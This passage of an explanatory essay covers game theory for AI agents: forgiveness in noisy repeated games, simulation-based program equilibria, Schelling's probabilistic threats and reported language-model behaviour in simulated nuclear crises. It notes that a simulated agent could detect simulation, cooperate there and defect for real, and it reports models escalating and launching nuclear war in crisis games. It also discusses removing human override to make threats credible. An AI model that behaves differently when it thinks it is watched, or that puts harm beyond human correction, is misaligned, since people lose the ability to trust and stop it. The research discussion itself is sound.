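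People don't use any of these rules very often when moves can go wrong. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8 and told the player whose move it was, but not the partner. The benefit of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost.

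In games with errors where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to try cooperating again after cooperation had broken down, doing so in 18% to 33% of rounds, compared with 6% to 28% without errors. Few players used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies let one or two defections pass before punishing, as tit-for-two-tats does, and earned more than uncooperative strategies.

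This patience worked because few opponents took advantage of it. As the table shows, an opponent that knows it faces tit-for-two-tats can defect every other round and average 4. The people in the experiment never played two games with the same partner, so they had little chance to learn whom they could exploit. An AI agent that plays the same rule against thousands of others, any of which can record its behavior, is much easier to exploit, so it has more reason to make its leniency random.

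### Language models after a defection

A language model told only to maximize its points follows none of these rules reliably. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player defected once, a rule game theorists call grim trigger. It deters deliberate defection, but if both agents follow it, the first mistake permanently reduces their payoff from 3 a round to 1.

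The problem isn't limited to GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites Akata's paper and two others as evidence that language models, like people, have difficulty restoring trust after a betrayal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have come to behave alike in competitive games but still differ in cooperation across providers and generations. A company that switches its agent to a newer model may therefore unintentionally change how the agent responds to a hostile move.

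Much of the recent research isn't designed to measure how a feud ends. *Tracking Representations* pits a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model against an opponent with a fixed strategy. This can show how the model reacts to a defection, but a feud develops only when both agents react to each other. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) enters language models in a tournament with classical strategies, and reports that the models' wins and lead in points both grow as games get longer. A lead in points is a poor guide to recovery from feuds. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, since it only defects in reply, yet it won Axelrod's tournaments because both sides scored well in its games.

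*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has models from five open-weight families play 100 rounds against either one opponent or a changing series of opponents. The actions are called blue and yellow to make the models less likely to recognize the game and repeat what they have read about it. Two details limit what the experiment shows about AI agents. First, the prompt describes the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, so the results concern how well models imitate people. Second, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the 5 in Axelrod's game. This raises the highest safe forgiveness rate from one third to two thirds, so some rates that are safe in this experiment would be exploitable in Axelrod's game.

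A designer can test for feuds by letting two copies of the agent cooperate for 20 rounds, reversing one move, and counting the further defections before both cooperate again. Repeating this a few dozen times gives an average to compare with the table above, where generous tit-for-tat takes two further defections and contrite tit-for-tat takes one. The designer should also try reversing a move only in what the other agent sees, since an agent may handle its own mistakes well but miscommunication badly. Simulated military crises also test retaliation, but they add threats, which work differently.

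If the agents fail the test, the fix should go in the code around the model. The code can check whether the other side's last move was hostile, draw a random number if it was, and tell the model to cooperate when the number falls below the chosen probability. Classifying real actions is the difficult part, because a late delivery, a price cut or a refused request may or may not be a defection. Every misclassification raises the error rate that forgiveness has to compensate for.

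### When each agent simulates the other

Forgiveness works only in repeated encounters, but two computer programs can cooperate conditionally even in a single encounter. If each can read or run the other's code before acting, it can respond to what the other is going to do.

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's move. Game theorists call an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. The oldest example uses a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

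That equilibrium breaks very easily. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained that two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other states the same rule in the reverse order. Companies that write their agents separately would almost never produce identical text.

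A more natural program would simulate its opponent and make the same move. This works if only one program does it. If both do, program A simulates program B, which simulates A, and so on, so neither ever returns a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes the loop with a small random chance of cooperating outright. His program, the epsilon-grounded FairBot, works as follows:

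1. With probability *ε*, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, giving it FairBot's own code as input, and copies the move that comes back.

When two FairBots meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has an independent chance *ε* of cooperating immediately instead of simulating. The chain continues past *n* runs with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability one. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though *ε* is small.

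The average number of runs is the sum of the probabilities that each run takes place, 1 + (1 − *ε*) + (1 − *ε*)² + …, which equals 1/*ε*. With *ε* at 0.05, each player's decision takes 20 runs on average, and about one decision in 170 takes more than 100. Making this many runs is slow and expensive if each one is a call to a large language model. Oesterheld told Filan that a program could avoid most of this work by recognizing another FairBot and working out the result without making the calls.

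Oesterheld notes that the program plays a simulated version of tit-for-tat. Its unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round in which the program copies the opponent's last move.

### How large *ε* can be

A larger *ε* makes the program faster but easier to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, FairBot cooperates with probability *ε*, so the opponent averages 5*ε* + 1(1 − *ε*) = 1 + 4*ε*. The opponent would get 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting if *ε* is at most one half.

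Setting *ε* to one half is safe only against opponents that don't randomize. If the opponent chooses its move by tossing a fair coin, FairBot cooperates outright half the time and otherwise copies a simulated toss, so it cooperates with probability 3/4, independently of the opponent's real move. The opponent then averages 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 when it cooperates and 5 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 4 when it defects. Its overall average is 3.125, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

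Ruling this out limits how large *ε* can be. An opponent that defects with a small probability *d* gains 2 points each time, or about 2*d* on average. FairBot catches a defection in simulation and copies it with probability (1 − *ε*)*d*, and the opponent then loses 3 points. Defecting is unprofitable if 3(1 − *ε*) is at least 2, so *ε* can be at most one third. Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit for the same reason: at least two thirds of defections must be answered with a defection.

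*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds, but for a game in which defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 4. In that game, randomizing gives the opponent no extra advantage.

A very small *ε* stays safely below the limit but makes the program more sensitive to errors. FairBot copies the move it gets back, so one wrong move anywhere in the chain can reach the real decision. If each run returns the wrong move 1% of the time, two FairBots with *ε* at 0.05 each defect in about 14% of games. With *ε* at 0.3, each defects in about 3%, and a decision takes just over three runs on average. A value slightly below the limit is therefore better than a very small one, as long as the designer knows the payoffs well enough to calculate the limit.

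### Other programs and larger groups

FairBot also cooperates with programs built on different principles, including some that cooperate only if they can find a mathematical proof that the opponent will. Two copies of such a program don't loop when they face each other, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let *X* be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program's definition ensures that if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true, and the proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any system that can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" can also prove *X* itself. Each program therefore finds a proof and cooperates, with no randomness.

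Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and three kinds of proof-based program all cooperate with one another, although one of them does so only if *ε* is small enough. So two companies could choose different methods and still cooperate. Simulation is easier to put into practice, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, while running it is straightforward.

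Oesterheld's original method fails with three or more agents. With three, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − *ε*) new runs on average. If *ε* is below one half, that is more than one, so the runs tend to multiply instead of dying out. Simulating only one randomly chosen agent limits the number of runs, but then the program can't always tell whom to punish. If the simulated agent 2 defects, it may only be punishing agent 3.

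Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *ε*. Suppose *ε* is 0.3 and the sequence begins 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1. Three numbers come before the first low one, so each program simulates three earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game by running all the programs on shortened sequences that start at 0.1, then at 0.9, then at 0.5. A program whose sequence starts at 0.1 acts without simulating any others, so the process has to end. Because all the programs simulate the same history, they agree on which one defected first.

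They prove that with a shared draw, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every agent more than the others could force it to accept. With only private draws, simulation can't achieve all of these outcomes. Oesterheld explained to Filan that when two agents each simulate a third using their own random numbers, one may see a defection and punish it while the other sees cooperation and keeps cooperating. If the punishment works only when both join in, the third agent can occasionally defect without being effectively punished. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to agents that have private information and can choose to reveal it.

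Transparent programs can sustain many outcomes, but many of these are poor. In one of Oesterheld's examples, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60% of the time. The second player's program threatens to always defect if the first player submits any other program. With the payoffs used here, the first player would average 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player has no reason to deviate, since it would then get only 1. Transparent programs can therefore escape mutual defection and still lead to an arrangement that one player would never have chosen.

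### Agents that can't see each other's code

The main objection to program equilibrium is that companies seldom let competitors read or run their agents. Oesterheld accepts this, telling Filan that in practice an agent usually won't see its opponent's full source code, and that revealing it may be undesirable anyway. Trading programs, for example, play a nearly zero-sum game, so a firm loses by revealing how its program works. Auctioneers do publish their rules, but endless mutual prediction doesn't arise there because only one side is transparent.

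Simulation requires less disclosure than the objection implies, because an agent only needs to run the other program, not understand it. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating people's prompts to language models as the programs. If two agents run on the same publicly available model and exchange prompts, each can simulate the other without seeing the model's internal workings. They also mention smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

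Even then, the simulated agent must be unable to tell that it is being simulated. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter, earning 5 while FairBot earned 0. Software agents have many possible clues, such as the time, missing network connections or an unfamiliar account name. Each side must also actually run the program it shows, and the other side can't verify this by reading the code.

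Weaker forms of transparency may sometimes be enough. Oesterheld and others have studied agents that see only a signal of how similar their opponent is to them, and some of their results show that this signal adds good equilibria without adding bad ones. Two companies could give their agents such a signal by having a trusted third party compare the programs and report their similarity as a single number.

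## Threatening a chance of disaster

A risky threat exposes both sides to a chance of disaster unless the opponent gives way, whereas random forgiveness gives the opponent an unearned chance of a friendly move. An agent might make a risky threat in a standoff like Chicken, when nobody would believe that it would cause the disaster for certain. Schelling worked out the idea in two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He had nuclear war in mind, but the logic also applies to software agents with much less at stake.

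### Why a smaller threat can work better

Suppose agents A and B belong to different companies and both want to run a job on a shared server. B is about to go first. If B gave up its turn, B would lose 10 and A would gain 10. If the server crashed, each would lose 100. A threatens to crash the server unless B waits.

B has little reason to believe A's threat to crash the server. If B ignores it, A can either crash the server and lose 100, or let B go first and lose nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, describes this as a built-in weakness of threats. They are implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, who therefore has to make them plausible enough. One way is to give up control, for example by handing the decision to a program that A can't stop.

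A threat can fail even if B would believe it, because the message may get lost or B may already have started its job and be unable to stop. Schelling points out that a threat burdens the one who makes it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. If threats never failed, A could threaten any harm without risk to itself. Because they sometimes do, A should threaten no more than it needs to.

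A can shrink the threat by threatening only a chance of a crash. If B defies A and a crash follows with probability *r*, B loses 100*r* on average, so it prefers to wait when *r* is above 10%. The table assumes that B still fails to comply one time in five, for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat.

| Risk if B defies | What B does | Chance of a crash | A's average loss from crashes | A's average result |
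|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always defies | 5% | 5 | −5 |
| 12% | Waits four times in five | 2.4% | 2.4 | +5.6 |
| 50% | Waits four times in five | 10% | 10 | −2 |
| 100% | Waits four times in five | 20% | 20 | −12 |

Threatening a 12% chance of a crash persuades B as often as threatening a certain crash, and A's average loss from crashes is about an eighth as large. The threat is worth making only if the risk is between 10% and 40%. Above 40%, on average, A loses more from crashes than the 8 it gains from B's waiting.

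Choosing a risk just above 10% works only if A knows B's payoffs. If B would actually lose 15 by waiting, B will defy any risk below 15%, and A will lose 12 on average from the 12% threat without deterring B. Schelling assumes in his calculation that every opponent is either of the expected kind or impossible to deter. He notes that if opponents instead vary by degrees in how hard they are to deter, a larger risk deters more of them.

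He also shows that a guaranteed penalty of 12 would work as well in this case as a 12% chance of losing 100. Software agents can often impose a small penalty directly, by charging a fee or suspending access for an hour. A lottery makes sense only if the one harm available is too large and can't be divided.

### Who controls the draw

Suppose B defies the 12% threat and A's random draw comes up "crash". A now faces the same choice as before, between losing 100 and losing nothing, and will probably ignore the draw. B can foresee this, so a lottery that A controls makes the threat smaller but not much more believable.

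Schelling therefore argues that the final decision must lie partly outside the threatener's control. Uncertainty about what the threatener will decide isn't enough, because the opponent can guess that it will decide not to act. In his purest example, a government sets up a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The government tells the enemy the odds and shows that only compliance will stop the box. In a more everyday example, a person in a rowing boat wants the other passenger to row. Nobody would believe a threat to drown them both, but rocking the boat creates a real danger that it will tip over.

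The box is a lottery with known odds, and it stops when the enemy complies. Nobody knows how likely a rocking boat is to tip over, and it might still tip after the other passenger picks up the oars. Brinkmanship, the deliberate use of such shared risks, usually resembles the boat. Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper, where neither the person standing on it nor anyone watching can be sure how likely a slip is.

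In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". They add that the threatener must be able to lower the risk quickly once the opponent complies. Otherwise the opponent gains nothing by complying.

A threat meant to stop an opponent from acting doesn't have to take effect until the opponent acts, but a threat meant to make the opponent do something usually has to take effect before the opponent complies. Both sides are then in danger from the beginning. If a box were certain to go off on the first day, the opponent would have no time to give in. Schelling argues that the small probability is necessary in this situation.

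### A contest in taking risks

Suppose A has set up a process with a 1% chance per week of crashing the server, and A can still shut it down. B has to decide whether to give up its turn now or hold out for another week. Holding out carries a 1% risk of losing 100 instead of 10, which raises B's expected loss by about 0.9. If A gives up during the week, B avoids losing 10. B therefore holds out as long as it thinks A is more than about 9% likely to give up that week. A makes a similar calculation about B, so the standoff can continue even though both would like it to end.

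Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The economist Barry Nalebuff co-wrote two analyses of such contests in the mid-1980s, then wrote about nuclear standoffs in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986). Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a war of attrition. In their model, each side knows how bad a disaster would be for itself but not for the other, and the risk of disaster rises every day until one side concedes.

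A one-round version shows how private information causes disasters. A side loses 1 if it concedes while the other holds firm, and gains 1 if it holds firm while the other concedes. If both hold firm, disaster happens. Each side's loss from disaster is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only that side knows the figure.

In equilibrium, a side holds firm if its loss from disaster is below some threshold *c*, so the other side holds firm with probability *c*/10. A side exactly at the threshold does equally well either way. Conceding earns −*c*/10 on average, and holding firm earns (1 − *c*/10) − *c* × *c*/10. These are equal when *c*² = 10, so *c* is about 3.16. Each side holds firm 32% of the time, and disaster strikes in 10% of standoffs.

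Only 1% of standoffs are between two sides that would both rather suffer the disaster than concede. In the other 9%, at least one side would have preferred to concede if it had known the other would hold firm.

Raising the risk gradually makes this worse. Suppose the same two sides first go through a milder round, in which mutual defiance brings only a 10% risk of disaster. By Dixit and colleagues' equations, each side now holds out in the first round 86% of the time, hoping that the other will concede. The extra round raises the total chance of disaster from 10% to about 15%. A single agent facing a passive opponent can reduce its losses by threatening a smaller risk, but when both sides can hold out, small early risks encourage both to keep waiting.

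Dixit and colleagues modeled the Cuban missile crisis as 13 daily rounds, with a risk that started at 1%, passed 20% in the middle and rose sharply in the last days. They assumed a 10% chance that a leader was the type who would never concede. The cumulative probability of disaster came to nearly 60%. They stress that their inputs are informed guesses, so the result only roughly indicates the danger.

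*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) presents a model of brinkmanship in which the state with the greatest resolve does not always win, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win. An agent programmed to be more stubborn may therefore lose more often, as well as run a higher risk of disaster.

The Rising Powers Initiative summarizes a later model by Powell in which using more military power also creates more risk. When the risk rises more steeply with the power used, major clashes become less likely but minor ones more likely. A designer who makes a standoff between agents more dangerous may therefore still see minor clashes.

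### The case against risky threats

Supporters can point to the lower expected loss in the server example, and to Cuba, where the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles without a war. Critics reply that the method can itself become an escalation trap. The classic model of such a trap is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. Two people bid for a dollar, and both must pay their last bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar.

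Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A quits, it loses 95 cents. If it bids $1.05 and B quits, it loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice, so each new bid can look sensible even though both are now certain to lose money. *The risk of divergence* (2015) argues that fully rational bidders may keep bidding forever.

The auction also has equilibria without escalation. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) shows that one bidder always continuing while the other always stops is an equilibrium, but the bidders have to settle who does which. If both instead quit at random, with bids rising in 5-cent steps, each new bid adds 10 cents to its bidder's cost, so it breaks even when the other bidder quits in response 10% of the time. If both quit at that rate, together they spend about a dollar on average to win the dollar. A shared coin toss before the first bid would decide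 who bids. The loser would have no reason to bid against someone who will always continue, so each would gain almost 50 cents on average.

Brinkmanship can trap agents in the same way if each additional risk looks small compared with the loss from giving in. Unlike a bidder in the auction, however, an agent that survives ten weeks of a 1% weekly risk has lost nothing that it needs to win back. It should base its decision to continue only on its estimate of what the opponent will do next, which a designer can have it recalculate every round.

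A second objection is that people still make decisions after a chance event. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that accidents don't start nuclear wars by themselves. If a pilot strays across a border or a local commander shoots down a plane, leaders on both sides can still choose whether to escalate. Pauly and McDermott cite Powell's 1985 argument that Schelling's kind of threat also depends on somebody acting irrationally.

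Pauly and McDermott think brinkmanship works because leaders under pressure may respond out of anger, fear or a desire for revenge, and their opponents know this. A coolly calculating software agent wouldn't provide that kind of uncertainty. Whatever the probability is set to, B can expect the agent's operators to override the draw if they can, and removing that ability makes the threat believable but also prevents them from correcting a mistake.

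The third objection is that small risks add up. If each standoff carries an independent risk *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* standoffs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Risk each time | After 10 times | After 50 times | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in a weekly risk | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2.4%, from a 12% threat that fails one time in five | 22% | 70% | 91% |
| 20%, from a certain threat that fails one time in five | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

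An agent that makes the 12% threat in 29 standoffs is more likely than not to cause at least one crash. If each crash costs 100 and the company can afford it, the average loss of 2.4 per standoff is still the right measure, but if the first crash would end the business, the company should look at the chance of having any crash at all. The certain threat is far worse in either case, but an agent may use the 12% threat more readily because it is less risky. If it makes more than about eight times as many threats as it would have made using the certain threat, it will cause more crashes in total.

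These calculations also assume that the threatener knows the risk, which it usually doesn't. According to Dixit and colleagues, President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade of Cuba began, and later, reportedly, at between a third and a half. Ellsberg, then a young adviser, and his immediate superiors put it at between 0.1% and 1%. They didn't know how far the leaders were losing control. The leaders lacked information too. When the US Navy challenged a Soviet submarine near the blockade line, the Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, which its crew considered firing.

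Dixit and colleagues advise anyone practicing brinkmanship to start with a small, safe step, raise the risk gradually, keep revising their estimate of the opponent, and be ready to back off if they start to lose control. This is sensible advice for one side, but the two-round example shows that it doesn't remove the danger that arises when both sides follow it.

### Handing the decision to a machine

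The obvious way to stop a threatener from calling off its own threat is to automate it. Schelling thought a more automatic roulette box might even be safer, since the enemy would have less reason to prolong the danger by testing the box owner's nerve. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly similar system called "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the last decision.

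In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. Some respondents read an ambiguous warning, some an explicit nuclear threat under human control, and some an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out.

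Respondents found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automated threats had some further advantage in all three samples, but not always on the same measures. Compared with an ambiguous warning, however, automated threats made members of the public see the country making them as more threatening and want more military spending. Members of the public, but not members of Parliament, also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use.

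This evidence shows what people believe when they read about a threat, not what governments do in a crisis. It also concerns a machine that carries out a fixed instruction rather than one that draws a random number. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and don't recommend them, but they warn that an adversary may want one for the advantage it could bring.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the concern to AI agents in general. Agents that can make binding promises can cooperate more easily, but the same ability lets them make believable threats, which makes extortion easier and may encourage brinkmanship. Since a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, owners have a reason to remove themselves from the decision. A false alarm could then set off the threatened harm with nobody able to stop it.

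### What language models do in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of crisis simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for rival countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each simulation lasted 14 days and that the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, but that most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

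How the models compare with people is less clear. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites a comparison with national security experts. In that comparison, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the simulation closest to Schelling's theory. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident.

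Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. That figure alone doesn't show that these actions made matters worse, since opponents might have been just as unlikely to back off after milder ones. But a risky threat depends on the other side being willing to give in, and these models at most reduced their aggression. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

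All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme level, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. (Payne's main text explains this, though some of his footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.) Just before one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 had described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited". The two accidents illustrate Schelling's slope, since a random slip is much more dangerous to an agent that has already gone most of the way down.

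The models sometimes tried to use uncertainty to their advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini treated its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Gemini didn't benefit much, winning only a third of its games, the fewest of the three. The instructions may have encouraged this behavior, because they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

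Gemini acted erratically to keep its opponents guessing about what it would choose, which Schelling considered a weak tactic and which differs from making a randomized threat. The accidents Payne imposed did take the outcome out of the players' control, but no player could offer to stop them in return for a concession. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has models repeatedly choose between attacking and waiting, and its basic version doesn't let them make such an offer either. So none of these experiments tested whether a language model would give in to a threat with a stated probability of disaster, or whether it would make such a threat sensibly.

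A test could use the server example, with points in place of real damage. One agent would face no threat, a threat of certain disaster, or a public random draw with a 5%, 12% or 50% chance of disaster, in which both sides would lose 100 points. The experimenter would run the draw, so that neither agent could cancel it, and count how often the first agent yields and how often the draw ends in disaster. An agent that understands the odds should defy the 5% threat and yield to the 12% and 50% threats. If it defies all of them, as the models in Payne's games might, lowering the probability will reduce the expected loss from the threat but won't make it more effective.

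## Using exploration to leave a poor arrangement

Agents can be stuck in a poor arrangement because none of them knows that a better one exists. Exploration can help them find it, but how well this works depends largely on how many agents have to try something new at the same time.

### How agents explore

In reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the payoff from each action *a*. In the simplest version of a method called Q-learning, it moves the estimate a fraction *α* of the way toward each new payoff *r*:

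*Q*(*a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*a*) + *αr*

If the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never retry an action that did badly the first time. Epsilon-greedy choice prevents this. With probability 1 − *ε*, the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability *ε* it picks among all the actions at random. With three actions and *ε* = 0.1, it takes the best-looking action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time.

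Boltzmann choice favors actions with higher estimates instead of treating all the alternatives alike. The agent picks action *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = e^(*Q*(*a*)/*T*) / Σ e^(*Q*(*b*)/*T*),

where the sum covers every available action *b*, and *T* is called the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 8, the agent picks the better one 51% of the time at a temperature of 50, 73% at 2 and 98% at 0.5. A language model's temperature setting uses the same formula to choose among possible next tokens.

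The right temperature depends on the size of the payoffs. With estimated payoffs of 1 and 0.8, a temperature of 2 makes the choice almost even. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) had to change this setting for a game with unusually small payoffs.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for being unpredictable during training. The agent maximizes its average payoff plus *τH*, where *H* = −Σ *P*(*a*) log *P*(*a*) is the entropy of its choices. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if it chooses every action with equal probability. For a single choice with known payoffs, the best policy under this objective is the Boltzmann rule with *T* = *τ*. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) warns that entropy and diversity bonuses can dominate learning until coordination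 collapses, and gets better results from an exploration budget that adapts during training.

Designers have to decide separately how much of this noise to keep after training. An exploring agent gives up some payoff now in return for information. Once its estimates are frozen, it gives up as much payoff by exploring but learns nothing. The losses also add up across a team. If ten agents each explore 10% of the time, all ten act on what they have learned in only 35% of rounds (0.9¹⁰). A deployed agent may still need chance to break ties or forgive a defection, but that randomness is part of its strategy. Mori and Johnson's method of randomly flipping an agent's final decision is an example of noise kept in deployment.

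### Why learners abandon the best action

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the "climbing game", a small game that researchers still use as a test. Both agents receive the payoff shown in the table, which neither knows in advance.

| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
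| **A plays a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is a0 with b0. But early in training, both agents choose more or less at random, so each learns what its actions earn on average against a random partner.

| Action | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| a0 or b0 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 |
| a1 or b1 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7 |
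| a2 or b2 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7 |

Both agents therefore drift toward their third action, which earns 5. B then discovers that b1 earns 6 against a2, and once B has switched, A discovers that a1 earns 7 against b1. They stop there because either agent would earn less than 7 by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this route and ended in the bad equilibrium. Researchers call the underlying problem relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer actions that do tolerably well with any partner over one that does very well with the right partner.

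More exploration of the same kind doesn't get the agents out of the poor arrangement. While B mostly plays b1, A gets −30 nearly every time it plays a0. B would have to play b0 in more than 77% of rounds before a0 became A's best action. Once the agents are playing a0 and b0, though, the best outcome is fairly easy to keep. A does best to stay with a0 as long as B strays less than about 35% of the time, split evenly between its other two actions.

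Seeing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that recorded the payoff of every pair of actions. These agents eventually learned that a payoff of 11 was available, but they still judged each action by what the partner usually did, so they behaved much like agents that saw only their own payoffs. They conclude that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration declines in the right way. As exploration declines, each further improvement also takes longer to find.

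Even agents that have found the best pair earn less if they keep exploring. If both choose epsilon-greedily with *ε* = 0.1, their average payoff falls from 11 to about 7.7, mostly because they occasionally receive −30.

### Ignoring bad results at first

An agent can avoid the trap by judging each action by its best result instead of its average. The best results are 11, 7 and 6 for A's actions and 11, 7 and 5 for B's, so both agents choose their first action. Distributed Q-learning does this by never lowering an estimate. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers estimates, but more slowly than it raises them.

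Lenient learning starts out optimistic and gradually becomes realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, the agent always learns from a payoff at least as high as its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(*θT*)),

where *θ* sets the degree of leniency, and *T* is a temperature that drops by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. With *θ* = 1, the agent learns from 2% of low payoffs at the starting temperature of 50 and from 39% at a temperature of 2. Early on, a low payoff probably reflects a partner that is still experimenting. Later it is more likely to reflect the action itself.

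Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game and ran it 10,000 times. These are the shares of runs that found the best pair in the climbing game and in two versions where some or all payoffs vary randomly around the same averages.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Some random payoffs | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed (never lowers an estimate) | 100% | 28% | 39% |
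| Hysteretic (lowers estimates slowly) | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Pure optimism fails when payoffs are random because the agent mistakes a lucky result for a typical one. Plain Q-learning's 17% in the fixed game is probably luck. The best setting Wei and Luke found for it there used no random exploration. Without exploration, agents that start with all estimates at zero and break ties at random stick with the first pair that pays a positive amount, and an early −30 makes one of them avoid the action it needs to reach the 11. They find the 11 only if it is the first non-zero payoff they see, which happens one time in six because six of the nine pairs have non-zero payoffs.

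Lenient learning's success also depended on tuning. Wei and Luke set *θ* to 10 million in the fixed game but to only 10 when all payoffs were random. The higher value makes the agents ignore almost every low payoff until long after they have stopped exploring. A designer therefore has to know roughly how noisy the payoffs are to choose *θ*.

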